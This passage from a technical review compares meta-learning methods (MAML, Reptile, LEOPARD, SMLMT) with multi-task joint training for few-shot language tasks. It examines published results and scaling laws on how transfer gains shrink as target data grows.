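A one-weight model also leaves out one way that a start can reduce the number of labels needed. It has only one best value per task, so a long run finds that value from any start. In a large network, many settings of the weights fit a few examples equally well, and the start influences which one the run reaches. In the sine-wave tasks, for example, the phase is random, so the curves average to zero everywhere and joint training can do no better than learn to output zero. MAML and Reptile also produce a start that outputs roughly zero, but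 its internal features suit sine waves. After fitting the 10 points, the network also follows the curve between them. Training from an arbitrary start doesn't guarantee this, however many extra steps it runs.

### When joint training and meta-learning agree

The sine-wave network and the one-weight model each have one output for all tasks, so joint training has to compromise between tasks with different correct answers. MT-DNN has less of this problem because each source task has its own output head.

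*Bridging Multi-Task Learning and Meta-Learning* (Wang, Zhao and Li, 2021) compares two ways of training networks with a separate head for each task: joint training and ANIL, a version of MAML in which the inner loop changes only the head. Joint training optimises the shared layers and the heads together for a low loss, while ANIL optimises the shared layers for a low loss after the inner loop has fitted a head to each task. These are the same problem solved in a different order, except that a short inner loop limits how much the heads can change.

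Wang and colleagues prove that the two methods also end up with similar predictions on a new task. The average difference is at most

O(λτ + 1/L) + ε

where λ is the inner learning rate, τ the number of inner steps, L the number of layers, and ε an error that shrinks as the layers get wider. They put λτ between 0.01 and 0.5 in practice, and L at 12 or more in the best meta-learned models of the time. The O hides a constant that depends on the data, so these figures don't say how many predictions would differ.

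The theorem assumes extremely wide networks with random starting weights, squared-error loss, and training that follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. It also assumes that, on a new task, both models get a fresh random head and train only that head. Fine-tuning all of BERT from pretrained weights meets none of the assumptions about training. Still, the theorem gives a reason to expect small differences between the models when inner loops are short and tasks have their own heads. Similarly, in the hand-worked example, MAML settles at 0.88 with an inner step of 0.01 instead of 0.1, almost the same as joint training.

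Block, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models*, prove nearly the opposite for a different kind of fine-tuning. LoRA, a popular way to adapt large models cheaply, freezes each weight matrix and learns a small correction to it. The correction has a low rank, which means that it can change what the matrix does in only a few directions. Block and colleagues assume a linear model in which the right matrix for task t is A + Cₜ, where A is common to all tasks and Cₜ is a correction of rank r. Joint training on T source tasks with one shared matrix finds the average,

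A + (C₁ + ⋯ + C_T)/T

To adapt the joint start to a new task, LoRA has to remove all the old corrections and add the new one. This takes rank r(T + 1), where T is the number of source tasks and r is the rank of each correction. With 10 source tasks and r = 1, LoRA needs rank 11, compared with rank 1 for the new correction alone, so adding source tasks makes the joint start harder to adapt. The meta-learning objective gives each source task its own correction during training, and with three or more tasks, its only perfect solution has A as the shared matrix.

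These results are compatible because the joint training differs. Wang and colleagues give every source task its own head, while Block and colleagues make all tasks share a single matrix. Their proof also assumes unlimited source data and corrections that don't overlap. In both cases, the result seems to depend on whether source training lets the parts of the model that will later change differ between tasks. MT-DNN allows this in its heads, which is one reason to doubt that meta-learning on the same tasks would improve on it by much.

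### Generating the output head from examples

Basic MAML learns one set of starting weights for the whole model, including the classification head. This suits benchmarks in which every task has five classes. Language tasks have different numbers of labels, and "positive" in one task is unrelated to "entails" in another. A new random head for each task would avoid this problem, but the inner loop would then use its few steps to train that head.

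LEOPARD, the method that Bansal and colleagues developed in their work on few-shot learning across diverse tasks, computes the head from the labelled examples instead. It sorts a first batch of support examples by class and runs each through BERT. A small extra network g turns each result into a vector and a number, and their average over the examples of class n gives that class's row of the head and its bias:

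(wₙ, bₙ) = average of g(f(x)) over the examples x of class n

where f(x) is BERT's representation of x. Stacking the rows gives a head W with bias b for any number of classes. The predicted probabilities are softmax(W h(f(x)) + b), where h is another small network.

This deals with the naming problem before the first gradient step. Swapping the labels "entails" and "contradicts" throughout the support set would also swap the two rows of the head.

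LEOPARD then runs MAML's inner loop, which adjusts the generated head and some or all of BERT's layers. Without this step, extra examples would improve only the averages. Each inner step uses a fresh batch, because several steps on the batch that produced the head could overfit that batch. The outer loop trains BERT's starting weights, the network g and a separate inner step size for each layer, so that some layers can adapt faster than others. Bansal and colleagues use the first-order approximation throughout and split each task with more than two labels into two-way tasks, one for each pair of labels, so three-way inference becomes three tasks.

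### Making source tasks from unlabelled text

Even with such splitting, GLUE and SNLI provide only a handful of source tasks, which is a problem for meta-learning. If natural language inference is always the same task with the same labels, a large model can learn to do it directly, without using the support set. Its query loss will be low, but it will not have learned to adapt, because the inner loop will have done nothing useful.

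In *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Natural Language Classification Tasks*, Bansal, Jha and colleagues (2020) get around this by making tasks from raw text. Their method, SMLMT, picks a few words at random, collects sentences that contain each one, and blanks the word out. The sentences for each word form one class, and the classes are numbered arbitrarily. In one of their examples, class 1 contains sentences about American politics with "Democratic" blanked out, and class 2 contains sentences about Honolulu and Washington with "capital" blanked out. The query sentence, which says that New Delhi serves as the [blank] of India, belongs to class 2.

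The model has to work out from the support set which number stands for which word, because "capital" could just as well have been class 1. Every set of words makes a new task, so a vocabulary of 10,000 words yields about 167 billion three-way tasks. Bansal, Jha and colleagues generated around 2 million tasks from Wikipedia, with two, three or four classes each, and trained BERT on them with LEOPARD's head generator. In a hybrid version, each task is equally likely to come from this collection or from the labelled datasets.

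SMLMT is useful for testing the third premise because it needs no human labels. BERT's pretraining already included Wikipedia, so a starting point trained only on SMLMT differs from plain BERT mainly in how it is trained on text. If it does better with few labels, extra labelled data can't be the reason, but extra training time could be.

More recent work builds the same exercises into pretraining. Africa, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining*, trained models with 11 million to 570 million weights on a mixture of next-word prediction and SMLMT tasks with 32 classes and four support sentences per class. Only a small head changes in the inner loop. In the pseudocode in *Meta-Pretraining for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Named Entity Recognition in Low-Resource Philippine Languages* (2025), the program randomly assigns each batch of text to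 next-word prediction or an SMLMT exercise. In an exercise, it saves the head, takes several gradient steps on it with the support sentences, computes the query loss and restores the saved head. The next update of the main network uses the query loss, so the network learns features that a briefly trained head can use.

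## Meta-learned, multi-task and plain starting points compared

A fair test of the third premise, that the training method itself makes the difference, would give the meta-learned and multi-task starting points the same source labels, similar computation and equally careful tuning. None of the studies below fully meets all three conditions, so it matters which method each mismatch favors.

### Reptile and MT-DNN on GLUE

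Dou and colleagues used the four largest GLUE datasets as source tasks: MultiNLI, the Quora question pairs, SST-2 (film reviews) and QNLI, in which the model decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The target tasks were four smaller datasets: RTE, CoLA, the paraphrase dataset MRPC, and STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are. Starting from BERT-base, they trained on the source tasks with MAML, first-order MAML or Reptile, using five inner steps, then fine-tuned on each target task's full training set. They ran the public code to get the BERT and MT-DNN results. The table gives GLUE test scores, which are accuracies for RTE and MRPC and correlations scaled to 100 for CoLA and STS-B.

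| Starting point | RTE | CoLA | MRPC | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66.4 | 52.1 | 84.8 | 87.1 |
| MT-DNN | 75.4 | 51.7 | 86.3 | 87.6 |
| MAML | 76.4 | 53.4 | 85.8 | 88.0 |
| First-order MAML | 74.1 | 51.6 | 86.4 | 88.6 |
| Reptile | 77.0 | 53.2 | 86.7 | 88.7 |

Reptile beat BERT by 10.6 points on RTE, but MT-DNN beat it by 9.0. Reptile's 1.6-point lead over MT-DNN amounts to about 48 of the 3,000 pairs in RTE's test set and has a standard error of about 1.1 points. On CoLA, multi-task training did not help, and Reptile gained 1.1 points over BERT. First-order MAML scored below MT-DNN on both tasks, so the choice of meta-learning algorithm mattered more here than the choice between meta-learning and joint training.

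Dou and colleagues conclude that meta-learning produces better representations, but they do not state which source tasks their MT-DNN used. The original MT-DNN trained on all nine GLUE tasks, including these four targets. If theirs did too, the difference in source tasks favoured MT-DNN. Their MT-DNN also used a different optimiser, and the paper does not compare how much computation went into each starting point, so other differences could favour either side.

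Reptile's settings changed its RTE score by far more than 1.6 points. On the development set, it scored 83.0 percent with five inner steps of size 0.001, 81.2 with steps a tenth as large and 73.9 with steps ten times as large. Three steps gave 77.9 percent and seven gave 81.4. Sampling the source tasks uniformly instead of by size lowered the score to 75.7, and one schedule that alternated between the source tasks and the target task lowered it to 71.0.

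Dou and colleagues suggest that fewer steps hurt because Reptile then comes closer to joint training, but their numbers don't fit this explanation well. In the expansion by Nichol and colleagues, the term that separates Reptile from joint training has a relative weight of (k − 1)α/2, which is 0.0002 for the run with the smallest steps and 0.001 for the run with three steps. The run closest to joint training therefore scored 3.3 points higher than the next closest. RTE's development set has only about 280 pairs, so each score has a standard error of over 2 points and much of this variation could be noise.

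They also fine-tuned on 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 percent of SciTail, which was not among the source tasks. Reptile beats MT-DNN at every fraction, and its advantage is greatest when data is scarce, especially over BERT. This is the closest published counterpart to the MT-DNN curve with a meta-learned start, and the lead at all four fractions is some evidence that such a start helps. But the results chart has no error bars, and accuracy with the smallest samples can vary by 10 points from draw to draw. MultiNLI is a source task here too, so Reptile may also have learned much of what SciTail requires before training on any of its labels.

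Another experiment suggests a real difference between the methods. Dou and colleagues froze each model and trained small classifiers on its outputs to detect ten properties of a sentence. One property was whether two neighbouring words are in the wrong order, which classifiers using the final layer detected with 85.7 percent accuracy for BERT, 83.0 for Reptile and 75.6 for MT-DNN. Reptile's final layer did better than MT-DNN's on nine of the ten properties. Reptile seems to preserve more of what BERT learned in pretraining than MT-DNN does, which might explain the result on CoLA. A multi-task model might preserve as much if a lower learning rate or a shorter run kept its weights closer to BERT's.

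### LEOPARD with 4 to 32 examples per label

Bansal and colleagues tested LEOPARD, which generates its output head from labelled examples, on 17 target tasks. The source tasks for both LEOPARD and a multi-task BERT were seven GLUE datasets and SNLI. Five target tasks are close to a source task, namely SciTail and classifying reviews of four kinds of Amazon product as positive or negative. The other 12 are new and include labelling names in news articles and restaurant queries, sorting tweets about airlines and disasters, classifying politicians' messages and predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews. Each result is the mean of ten random samples, scored on the full test set.

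In a later paper on SMLMT (tasks made by blanking out words in Wikipedia sentences), Bansal and colleagues used the same target tasks and added a test with 32 examples per label. The table gives their reported averages for the 12 new tasks.

| Examples per label | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 38.1 | 37.0 | 48.6 | 55.3 |
| Multi-task BERT, all weights trained | 40.1 | 44.3 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
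| Multi-task BERT, only the head trained | 40.1 | 45.9 | 49.9 | 52.7 |
| LEOPARD | 46.0 | 50.9 | 55.5 | 57.0 |
| SMLMT, no labelled source tasks | 41.0 | 46.4 | 51.6 | 56.2 |
| Hybrid of LEOPARD and SMLMT | 48.7 | 53.7 | 58.4 | 60.8 |
| LEOPARD's lead over the better multi-task result | 5.9 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Hybrid's lead over the better multi-task result | 8.6 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 5.4 |

LEOPARD's lead of five or six points is much larger than any in the GLUE results, but most of it is gone by 32 examples per label. The printed averages may be weighted, because the plain means of the 12 task scores in the LEOPARD paper give smaller leads, which fall steadily from 5.3 points with 4 examples to 4.6 with 8 and 3.3 with 16.

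Much of LEOPARD's lead comes from the four Amazon rating tasks. With four examples per label, it beats the head-only multi-task model by 8.9 points on average on those tasks and by 3.4 points on the other eight. Bansal and colleagues gave the meta-learning methods extra validation tasks during source training, all built from Amazon reviews of other products, while the multi-task model had only the development sets of its own source tasks. LEOPARD did not train on the extra reviews, but validating on them could have favoured weights that suit Amazon reviews.

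The same concern applies to the Amazon tasks with two labels. On book reviews, LEOPARD scored 82.5 percent with four examples per label and 83.6 percent with 32. A multi-task model that reused the head trained on a related source task scored 74.8 and 82.2 percent, so LEOPARD's lead fell from nearly 8 points to just over 1. LEOPARD gained only about one point from the extra examples, which suggests that it could already classify these reviews almost as well as it ever would.

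On SciTail, the multi-task model that kept a trained head scored higher than LEOPARD at every training size. It scored 76.7, 76.9, 79.5 and 81.8 percent with 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples per label, while LEOPARD scored 69.5, 75.0, 77.0 and 79.4. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the many inference datasets among the source tasks. Fast adaptation can add little when the head has already learned the labels.

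LEOPARD differs from joint training in its head generator as well as its objective. Bansal and colleagues tested a version without the generator, in which every head started at zero, leaving something close to basic MAML. With 16 examples per label, development-set accuracy on naming entities in news fell from 69.0 to 44.8 percent. On sentiment and SciTail, accuracy fell by about two points. Joint training reached about 71 percent on the entity task's test set. On that task, at least, the generated head seems to account for LEOPARD's success, and MAML without it would probably have done much worse than joint training.

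LEOPARD also got more fine-tuning, with 100 to 150 passes over the target examples, compared with 5 to 10 for the multi-task model when all its weights could change. Bansal and colleagues chose the number of passes that worked best for each method on SciTail and Amazon electronics reviews, which was fair in principle. But both are two-label tasks close to a source task, and a model may need more passes to learn a new task with eight or thirteen labels.

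### Source tasks without labels

On the 12 new tasks, the model trained only on SMLMT beat plain BERT by 2.8, 9.4, 3.1 and 0.9 points as the number of examples per label rose from 4 to 32. It also slightly outperformed multi-task BERT at every size, although multi-task BERT had trained on eight labelled datasets. A better few-shot starting point therefore doesn't require labelled source data, at least for tasks unlike those in GLUE.

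The gain could still come from extra training time. Bansal and colleagues did not include a fair control, such as BERT trained for the same additional time on ordinary masked-word prediction. The SMLMT start also had LEOPARD's generated head and learned step sizes, which would help it even if the training tasks were of little value.

SMLMT did not improve inference on SciTail, where it scored 50.7 percent with four examples per label and 62.4 percent with 32, below plain BERT's 58.5 and 68.8. The inference ability of the multi-task and LEOPARD models must therefore have come largely from the labelled inference datasets.

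The hybrid, which trained on both kinds of task, did best on average at every size. It used the same algorithm as LEOPARD and beat it by 2.7 to 3.8 points, so the gain came from the added tasks. Its larger and more durable lead over joint training is good evidence for adding SMLMT tasks, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of meta-learning on them, because nobody trained the multi-task model on those tasks.

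### Joint training against three meta-learning algorithms

*CrossFit* (Ye, Lin and Ren, 2021) ran a larger comparison with much better-matched data. Ye and colleagues collected 160 language tasks, including classification, question answering and summarisation, and rewrote them all so that the model reads text and writes its answer as text. For both source and target tasks, each classification task had 16 training examples per class and every other task had 32 in total, with an equal number for validation. Because the meta-learning algorithms used the source validation examples for their query sets, the multi-task model was given these examples too.

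Ye and colleagues used BART-base, a text-to-text network with 139 million weights. After source training, they fine-tuned every starting point in the same way, with 1,000 updates on each target task and the learning rate and batch size chosen on the small validation set. They measured the average relative gain over fine-tuning without any source training, so a rise from 50 to 70 percent counts as a gain of 40 percent. They repeated the comparison with eight different splits of the tasks into sources and targets.

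| Source tasks → target tasks | Multi-task | MAML | First-order MAML | Reptile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 35.1 | 28.5 | 22.7 | 25.9 |
| Classification → classification | 11.7 | 9.4 | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| Mixed → classification | 11.8 | 9.7 | 13.8 | 14.3 |
| Other tasks → classification | 11.9 | 9.3 | 11.2 | 14.1 |
| Other classification → inference | 16.9 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 14.5 |
| Other classification → paraphrase | 18.2 | 17.9 | 21.6 | 19.7 |
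| Other questions → reading comprehension | 32.8 | 27.3 | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| Other questions → multiple choice | 12.2 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 7.7 |

Joint training came first in four of the eight rows, Reptile in three and first-order MAML in one. Full MAML did worse than joint training in every row. The average gain across the eight rows was 18.8 percent for joint training and 17.3 percent for Reptile, the best of the meta-learning algorithms. With the source data matched, meta-learning had no consistent advantage over joint training.

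The two approaches also tended to help the same targets. In the random split, the rank correlation between the gains from joint training and from MAML was 0.66, as one would expect if both mostly transfer the same knowledge from the source tasks. Some source tasks were very close to the targets. In the random split, one version of RTE was a source task and another was a target, and SICK is on both lists in the inference row. Such overlaps can help any starting point trained on the source tasks, and joint training had its largest lead over the best meta-learning algorithm in the random split.

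Joint training improved classification targets by about 12 percent, whether the sources were classification tasks or included no classification, which is harder to explain by overlap. Perhaps a text-to-text model first has to learn to give short answers, which many kinds of task can teach. Ye and colleagues conclude that similar formats are a poor guide to which tasks transfer.

Ye and colleagues call joint training surprisingly hard to beat and suggest several reasons. Memory limits restricted MAML and its first-order version to one inner step. Meta-learning is also sensitive to its settings, which they could not tune exhaustively, and the source tasks were unusually diverse. A better-tuned MAML might therefore beat joint training, but meta-learning takes more effort to get a good result.

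Ye and colleagues extended the experiment for three of the target tasks to as many as 4,096 examples, and then to the full training set. Both the meta-learned and multi-task starting points kept an advantage over plain BART up to about 2,000 examples. On MultiNLI, the advantage had faded by the time the model was trained on all 392,000 examples. Ye and colleagues report these results only as charts and do not discuss whether the difference between meta-learning and multi-task training changes as examples are added.

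### When only a prompt can change

Qin, Li and colleagues (2023) report results on that question in *Learning to Initialize*, using a setting that should suit meta-learning better. They use prompt tuning, which freezes the language model and trains only the prompt, here a sequence of 100 vectors placed before the input. Training on the source tasks sets the prompt's initial values. Joint training must find one prompt that works for all the source tasks, whereas meta-learning adapts the prompt to each task before measuring the loss. This setting resembles the low-rank fine-tuning that Block and colleagues analysed, where joint training was at a theoretical disadvantage.

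Qin and colleagues used CrossFit tasks and the larger model T5-large, and again gave meta-learning and joint training the same source examples. Across ten splits of the tasks, joint training beat all three meta-learning algorithms in five and lost to at least one of them in the other five. Which approach did better depended on the type of target task. With classification sources and targets, MAML gained 20.2 percent over ordinary prompt tuning, whereas joint training lost 5.6 percent. With question-answering sources and targets, joint training gained 25.7 percent, first-order MAML gained 16.6 percent and MAML lost 16.6 percent. Averaged over all ten splits, joint training gained 9.2 percent and first-order MAML 9.1 percent.

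The meta-learning settings were tuned for MAML on the random split and reused for the other algorithms, which could have handicapped Reptile in particular. But picking the best of three algorithms after seeing the results would give meta-learning more chances to win than joint training had.

For classification, Qin and colleagues then increased the number of target examples. The gains below are percentage improvements over ordinary prompt tuning on the same target data.

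| Target examples per class | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | +20.2 | +9.1 | +5.6 | +8.4 | +3.3 |
| Joint training | −5.6 | −14.2 | +2.0 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Difference | 25.8 | 23.3 | 3.7 | 8.6 | 2.7 |

MAML stays ahead throughout, but its lead shrinks by about 90% between 16 examples per class and the full training sets. It is surprising that joint training loses accuracy at the small sizes, since training on 45 related tasks ought to help. Joint training may have needed more than 16 source examples per class to learn a good shared prompt. Qin and colleagues found that it improved with more source data, whereas MAML did best with only 16 source examples per class. MAML still did better when both used the full source datasets, so a shortage of source data can explain only part of its lead.

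How much of the model can change also seems to matter. On paraphrase tasks, joint training gained 18.2 percent in CrossFit, where all the weights were trainable, but lost 5.2 percent with prompt tuning. The models and settings differ, but the results fit the theory that a single shared solution is a worse starting point when fine-tuning can't move far from it.

### Larger models and other kinds of training

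Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-LoRA*, applied first-order MAML to the 7-billion and 13-billion-weight versions of LLaMA 2, an open model from Meta. They trained only LoRA's low-rank corrections, with three inner steps per task. In one experiment, their method beat ordinary LoRA trained on all 439,950 examples while using only 250, drawn from five tasks. The scores below are averages of MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning problems) and MMLU's mathematics questions, which therefore count twice.

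| Training method and data | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, all 439,950 examples | 28.70 | 36.97 |
| LoRA, 50 examples per task | 36.75 | 43.51 |
| Meta-learned LoRA, 50 examples per task | 39.00 | 43.76 |
| LoRA, 100 examples per task | 36.99 | 44.06 |
| Meta-learned LoRA, 100 examples per task | 38.72 | 44.13 |

With meta-learning, the smaller model scored 10.3 points higher than with full-data LoRA, but 8.1 of those points could be gained with ordinary LoRA by training on fewer examples. For the larger model, the same change accounts for 6.5 of the 6.8 points gained. Full-data training probably damaged the smaller model, which then scored only 29.4 percent on MMLU, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Compared with LoRA trained on the same amount of data, meta-learning leads by about 2 points on the smaller model and by 0.25 points or less on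 the larger one. For both models, the lead is smaller with 100 examples per task than with 50.

These examples come from the training tasks, however, so the shrinkage is not a learning curve on a new task. Cheng and colleagues never fine-tune the resulting model on a target task. They test it as it is, with a few solved examples in the prompt. Removing the inner loop lowered the average score by about one point at most, so the loop seems to do some good even without later fine-tuning. These tests do not show whether it also provides a better starting point for fine-tuning.

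Africa and colleagues, who mixed SMLMT tasks into pretraining, also had no multi-task baseline. They compared their four models with ordinary models of the same design after 6,000 updates. The meta-learned models reached the ordinary models' training loss 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, but the three larger ones were worse at predicting separate test text. After all the weights were fine-tuned to recognise names of people, places and organisations, the largest meta-learned model scored 4.8 percent (relative) higher than its ordinary counterpart, while the smallest scored 3.0 percent lower.

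The paper reports conflicting results for transfer to Tagalog and Cebuano, two languages of the Philippines. One table shows an 8.1 percent improvement for the largest model after full fine-tuning, but another shows an 8.0 percent loss, and the text also describes a loss. When fine-tuning could change only the head, the meta-learned start was 9.0 percent better in the second table, so any advantage may depend on restricting what fine-tuning can change. All these differences are uncertain because each model had only one random seed.

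*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) applies MAML to preference training, in which a model learns from human choices between pairs of answers. Each language is a task, and the model trains on languages with plenty of comparisons before adapting to a new one. With 100 comparisons in the target language, this method improved win rates by up to 33.4 percent over standard preference training. The advantage persisted beyond 1,000 comparisons.

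The 33.4 percent gain is the largest among several languages and models. More importantly, a lead over standard training can come from the preference data in other languages as well as from the meta-learning objective. Lin and colleagues do argue mathematically that, under certain conditions, the meta-learned start adapts faster than a multi-task one. The argument assumes that the reward is a linear function of fixed features, so it supports the idea but doesn't establish how large the benefit would be in a language model.

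### Varied tasks and few gradient steps

On this evidence, the third premise fails as a general explanation. Joint training provides most of the gain over plain BERT on RTE and matches or beats meta-learning in about half of the better-controlled comparisons. Meta-learning leads most clearly on classification tasks with 4 to 32 examples per label, and its lead shrinks as the target data grows. Its supporters can reply that the comparisons use too few kinds of task for meta-learning and too much fine-tuning afterwards.

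There is direct evidence for the complaint about tasks. Bansal and colleagues found that the step sizes LEOPARD learned for its inner loop shrank towards zero in many layers, which they take as a sign of overfitting to its few source tasks. With steps this small, meta-learning is close to joint training, so the results don't measure how much the meta-learning objective helps. In the hybrid, most step sizes stayed well above zero. Qin and colleagues found that MAML's gain on classification rose with the number of source tasks, from 8.4 percent with 12 to 12.9 percent with 24 and 20.2 percent with 45.

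CrossFit is a problem for this argument because joint training still won by more than six percentage points on its random split, which had 120 varied source tasks. A defender could answer that even 120 tasks don't force a model to adapt if each always uses the same labels. A decisive comparison would train one starting point jointly and another by meta-learning, using the same large collection of tasks with shuffled labels and the same head for both.

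The complaint about fine-tuning follows from MAML's objective, which minimises the loss after a set number of steps. MAML's advantage should therefore be greatest when the user takes about that many. CrossFit trained MAML for one inner step and then took 1,000 on each target, while the prompt-tuning study took 3,000. In the earlier one-weight example, a large advantage after one step had almost disappeared after 50. Tests that stop after one, five or ten updates might favour meta-learning much more.

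LEOPARD trained with seven inner steps and kept its lead after 100 or more passes over the target examples, which suggests that a meta-learned start's advantage does not depend on a short training budget. The complaint also concerns updates, which take little compute when there are few labels. Needing fewer updates helps someone who must adapt a model for thousands of users or on a slow device, but someone short of labels benefits only if the model is still better when training has finished.

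## Why the gain shrinks as data grows

The fourth premise is that the result carries over to other tasks, data sizes and models. The MT-DNN curves already count against the part about data size, because a lead of about 30 points at 0.1 percent of the data falls to about one point at 100 percent. With more target examples, the gap could close, so that the earlier training saves labels but makes no difference to someone who has plenty of them. The earlier training could also become a handicap, or some lead could remain however many examples are added. Four measured points can't settle which of these is happening, and the half-point gap on the full SNLI training set is compatible with all three.

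Most research on this question measures loss instead of accuracy, because loss usually follows simpler curves.

### Pretraining measured in target data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, expressed the value of pretraining as an amount of target data. They trained networks of many sizes to predict Python code. Some networks started from random weights, and others had first trained on English text. Suppose a pretrained network reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on D_F characters of Python. A network of the same size that starts from random weights needs more Python to reach that loss. The extra amount is the effective data transferred, D_T. For networks with N weights, it followed a power law:

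D_T = k D_F^α N^β

For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. The data multiplier is the total effective data divided by the data actually used. When D_T is much larger than D_F, this is approximately

(D_F + D_T) / D_F ≈ D_T / D_F = k N^β / D_F^(1−α)

With α = 0.18, the multiplier falls as D_F^(−0.82), or by a factor of 6.6 for every tenfold increase in target data. Hernandez and colleagues also pretrained networks on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, for which k was 210,000 and α was 0.096. For a network with 40 million weights, the two fitted laws give:

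| Pretraining data | Python characters, D_F | Effective data transferred, D_T | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| Text | 30 million | 326 million | 11 |
| Text and other code | 300,000 | 546 million | 1,800 |
| Text and other code | 30 million | 849 million | 28 |

The law is only approximate. For text and 300,000 characters, the paper's plot shows a multiplier of about 1,000, twice what the formula gives.

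With 100 times as much Python, the multiplier for text pretraining falls by a factor of 44, although the amount of data saved more than doubles. MT-DNN likewise saves more SNLI labels as the dataset grows, while its multiplier falls. Adding other programming languages to the pretraining data raises the multiplier at both sizes but also makes it fall faster. A small α means that the multiplier falls quickly as the dataset grows. If α were zero, pretraining would be worth a fixed amount of Python, which would be a huge addition to a small dataset but a negligible one to a very large dataset.

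The law holds only in what Hernandez and colleagues call the low-data regime, where a network has at most a tenth of the Python they estimate a network of its size needs to get within 1 percent of the loss it would reach with unlimited data. D_T in the formula is always positive, so the formula cannot represent the harm that pretraining did in some experiments. Networks with a million weights did better starting from random weights than from pretrained ones when they had more than 100 million characters of Python. Some small pretrained networks never caught up with those that started from random weights, even with 10 or 100 times the data that a network of their size needs.

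Hernandez and colleagues use the term "ossification" for the idea that pretraining leaves the weights in a state from which they can't fully adapt. The result at large data sizes is negative transfer, where the pretrained model does worse than one trained from scratch and their curves cross. But the researchers took their training settings from work on ordinary language modelling and did little tuning for Python, so better settings might have removed this effect. They also caution that large networks might behave differently.

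The same method saves less training data in *Beyond IceBERT* (2026), which compares Icelandic language models trained from scratch with models that start from existing weights. At the smallest of three sizes, a model that started from existing weights and used an eighth of the training text did not score significantly worse on any of four tasks than the model trained from scratch. At the middle size, it needed a quarter of the text.

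These multipliers compare a pretrained start with random weights, so they don't apply directly to MT-DNN and BERT, which are both pretrained. The Python multipliers are also based on text-prediction loss rather than accuracy on a labelled task. In both comparisons, the multiplier falls as target data grows, but its size will differ.

### Pre-learned data

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, studied pretrained models and much smaller datasets. They fine-tuned 30 models, with 100 million to 7 billion weights, on translation, summarisation and a mixture of instructions. The number of examples doubled from 200 up to 1.6 million, and they searched for good training settings at each size. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the loss fell slowly at first and then settled into the straight line of a power law. The older formulas they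 tested can't produce a slow start, because their curves can only get flatter as data grows. Lin and colleagues therefore proposed

L(D) = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

where D is the number of target examples, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and B and β set the height and steepness of the curve. D_l is the pre-learned data size. It stands for what the model already knew about the task, in the same units as D^β. While D^β is small compared with D_l, new examples hardly change the denominator, which explains the slow first phase. The average error of the fit was 0.007, compared with 0.036 for the older formula with the same number of constants.

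Now take two starting points that differ only in D_l, with the values D₁ for the weaker and D₂ for the stronger. The gap between their losses is

B / (D₁ + D^β) − B / (D₂ + D^β) = B (D₂ − D₁) / [(D₁ + D^β)(D₂ + D^β)]

For large D, both brackets are close to D^β, so the gap falls as D^(−2β). The part of the loss that training can still remove falls only as D^(−β). The gap therefore vanishes faster than the loss itself, and the curves meet. The weaker start catches up with D′ examples, where D₁ + D′^β = D₂ + D^β. With B = 40, β = 0.5, E = 0, D₁ = 10 and D₂ = 40, this gives:

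| Target examples | Loss, weaker start | Loss, stronger start | Gap | Data multiplier | Examples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 16 | 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.364 | 0.286 | 0.078 | 1.7 | 6,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0396 | 0.0385 | 0.0011 | 1.06 | 60,900 |

The stronger start always keeps its advantage. As the dataset grows, it saves more examples, but those examples become a tiny share of the total.

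The SNLI results roughly fit this pattern. The accuracy gap between BERT and MT-DNN falls about as n^(−0.6), which would make β about 0.3 if error rates followed the same law as loss. With B = 227 and E = 4.7, both in percentage points of error, and D_l = 0 for BERT and 8 for MT-DNN, the law gives gaps of 6.5, 2.0 and 0.6 points at 1, 10 and 100 percent of the data, close to the measured 7.1, 1.7 and 0.5. At 0.1 percent it gives 19 points instead of 29.6, mainly because BERT scores lower than the law predicts, possibly due to undertraining on the 549 pairs. These constants were chosen to fit eight numbers, so the agreement is only suggestive.

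The two starts may also differ in B, β or E. If they differ in E, one of them eventually takes a permanent lead, and it may not be the one that was ahead at first. Lin and colleagues found that a model's loss after fine-tuning on a small subset poorly predicted its loss after fine-tuning on the whole dataset. In some cases the correlation was negative, so choosing the model that did best on the small subset was worse than choosing at random.

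### A gain traced to one circuit

Most studies represent what the model has already learned only as a number in a formula. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, identified it inside a network. They trained language models with 127 million weights in two stages. The first stage used a small corpus of natural language, of part-of-speech tags, or of an artificial language of nested and crossing brackets. They then replaced the tokenizer and reset the layers tied to the old vocabulary before the second stage, which was ordinary training on English text.

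After 10 million words of second-stage training, the best models that had started on English had 45 percent lower perplexity than models that had skipped the first stage. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.) Starting on German or Turkish lowered it by 35 and 37 percent, respectively, so most of the benefit did not depend on knowing English.

Most of the benefit came from an induction circuit, a small group of attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If the text contains "a b c" and later "a b", the circuit predicts "c". Fittschen and colleagues copied the circuit and the network's first layer into a model with otherwise random weights, which gave 79 percent of the full benefit after 30 million words. Resetting the same parts of the pretrained model left only 6 percent of the benefit. A circuit they built by hand, without copying any trained weights, worked as well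 as the whole pretrained model.

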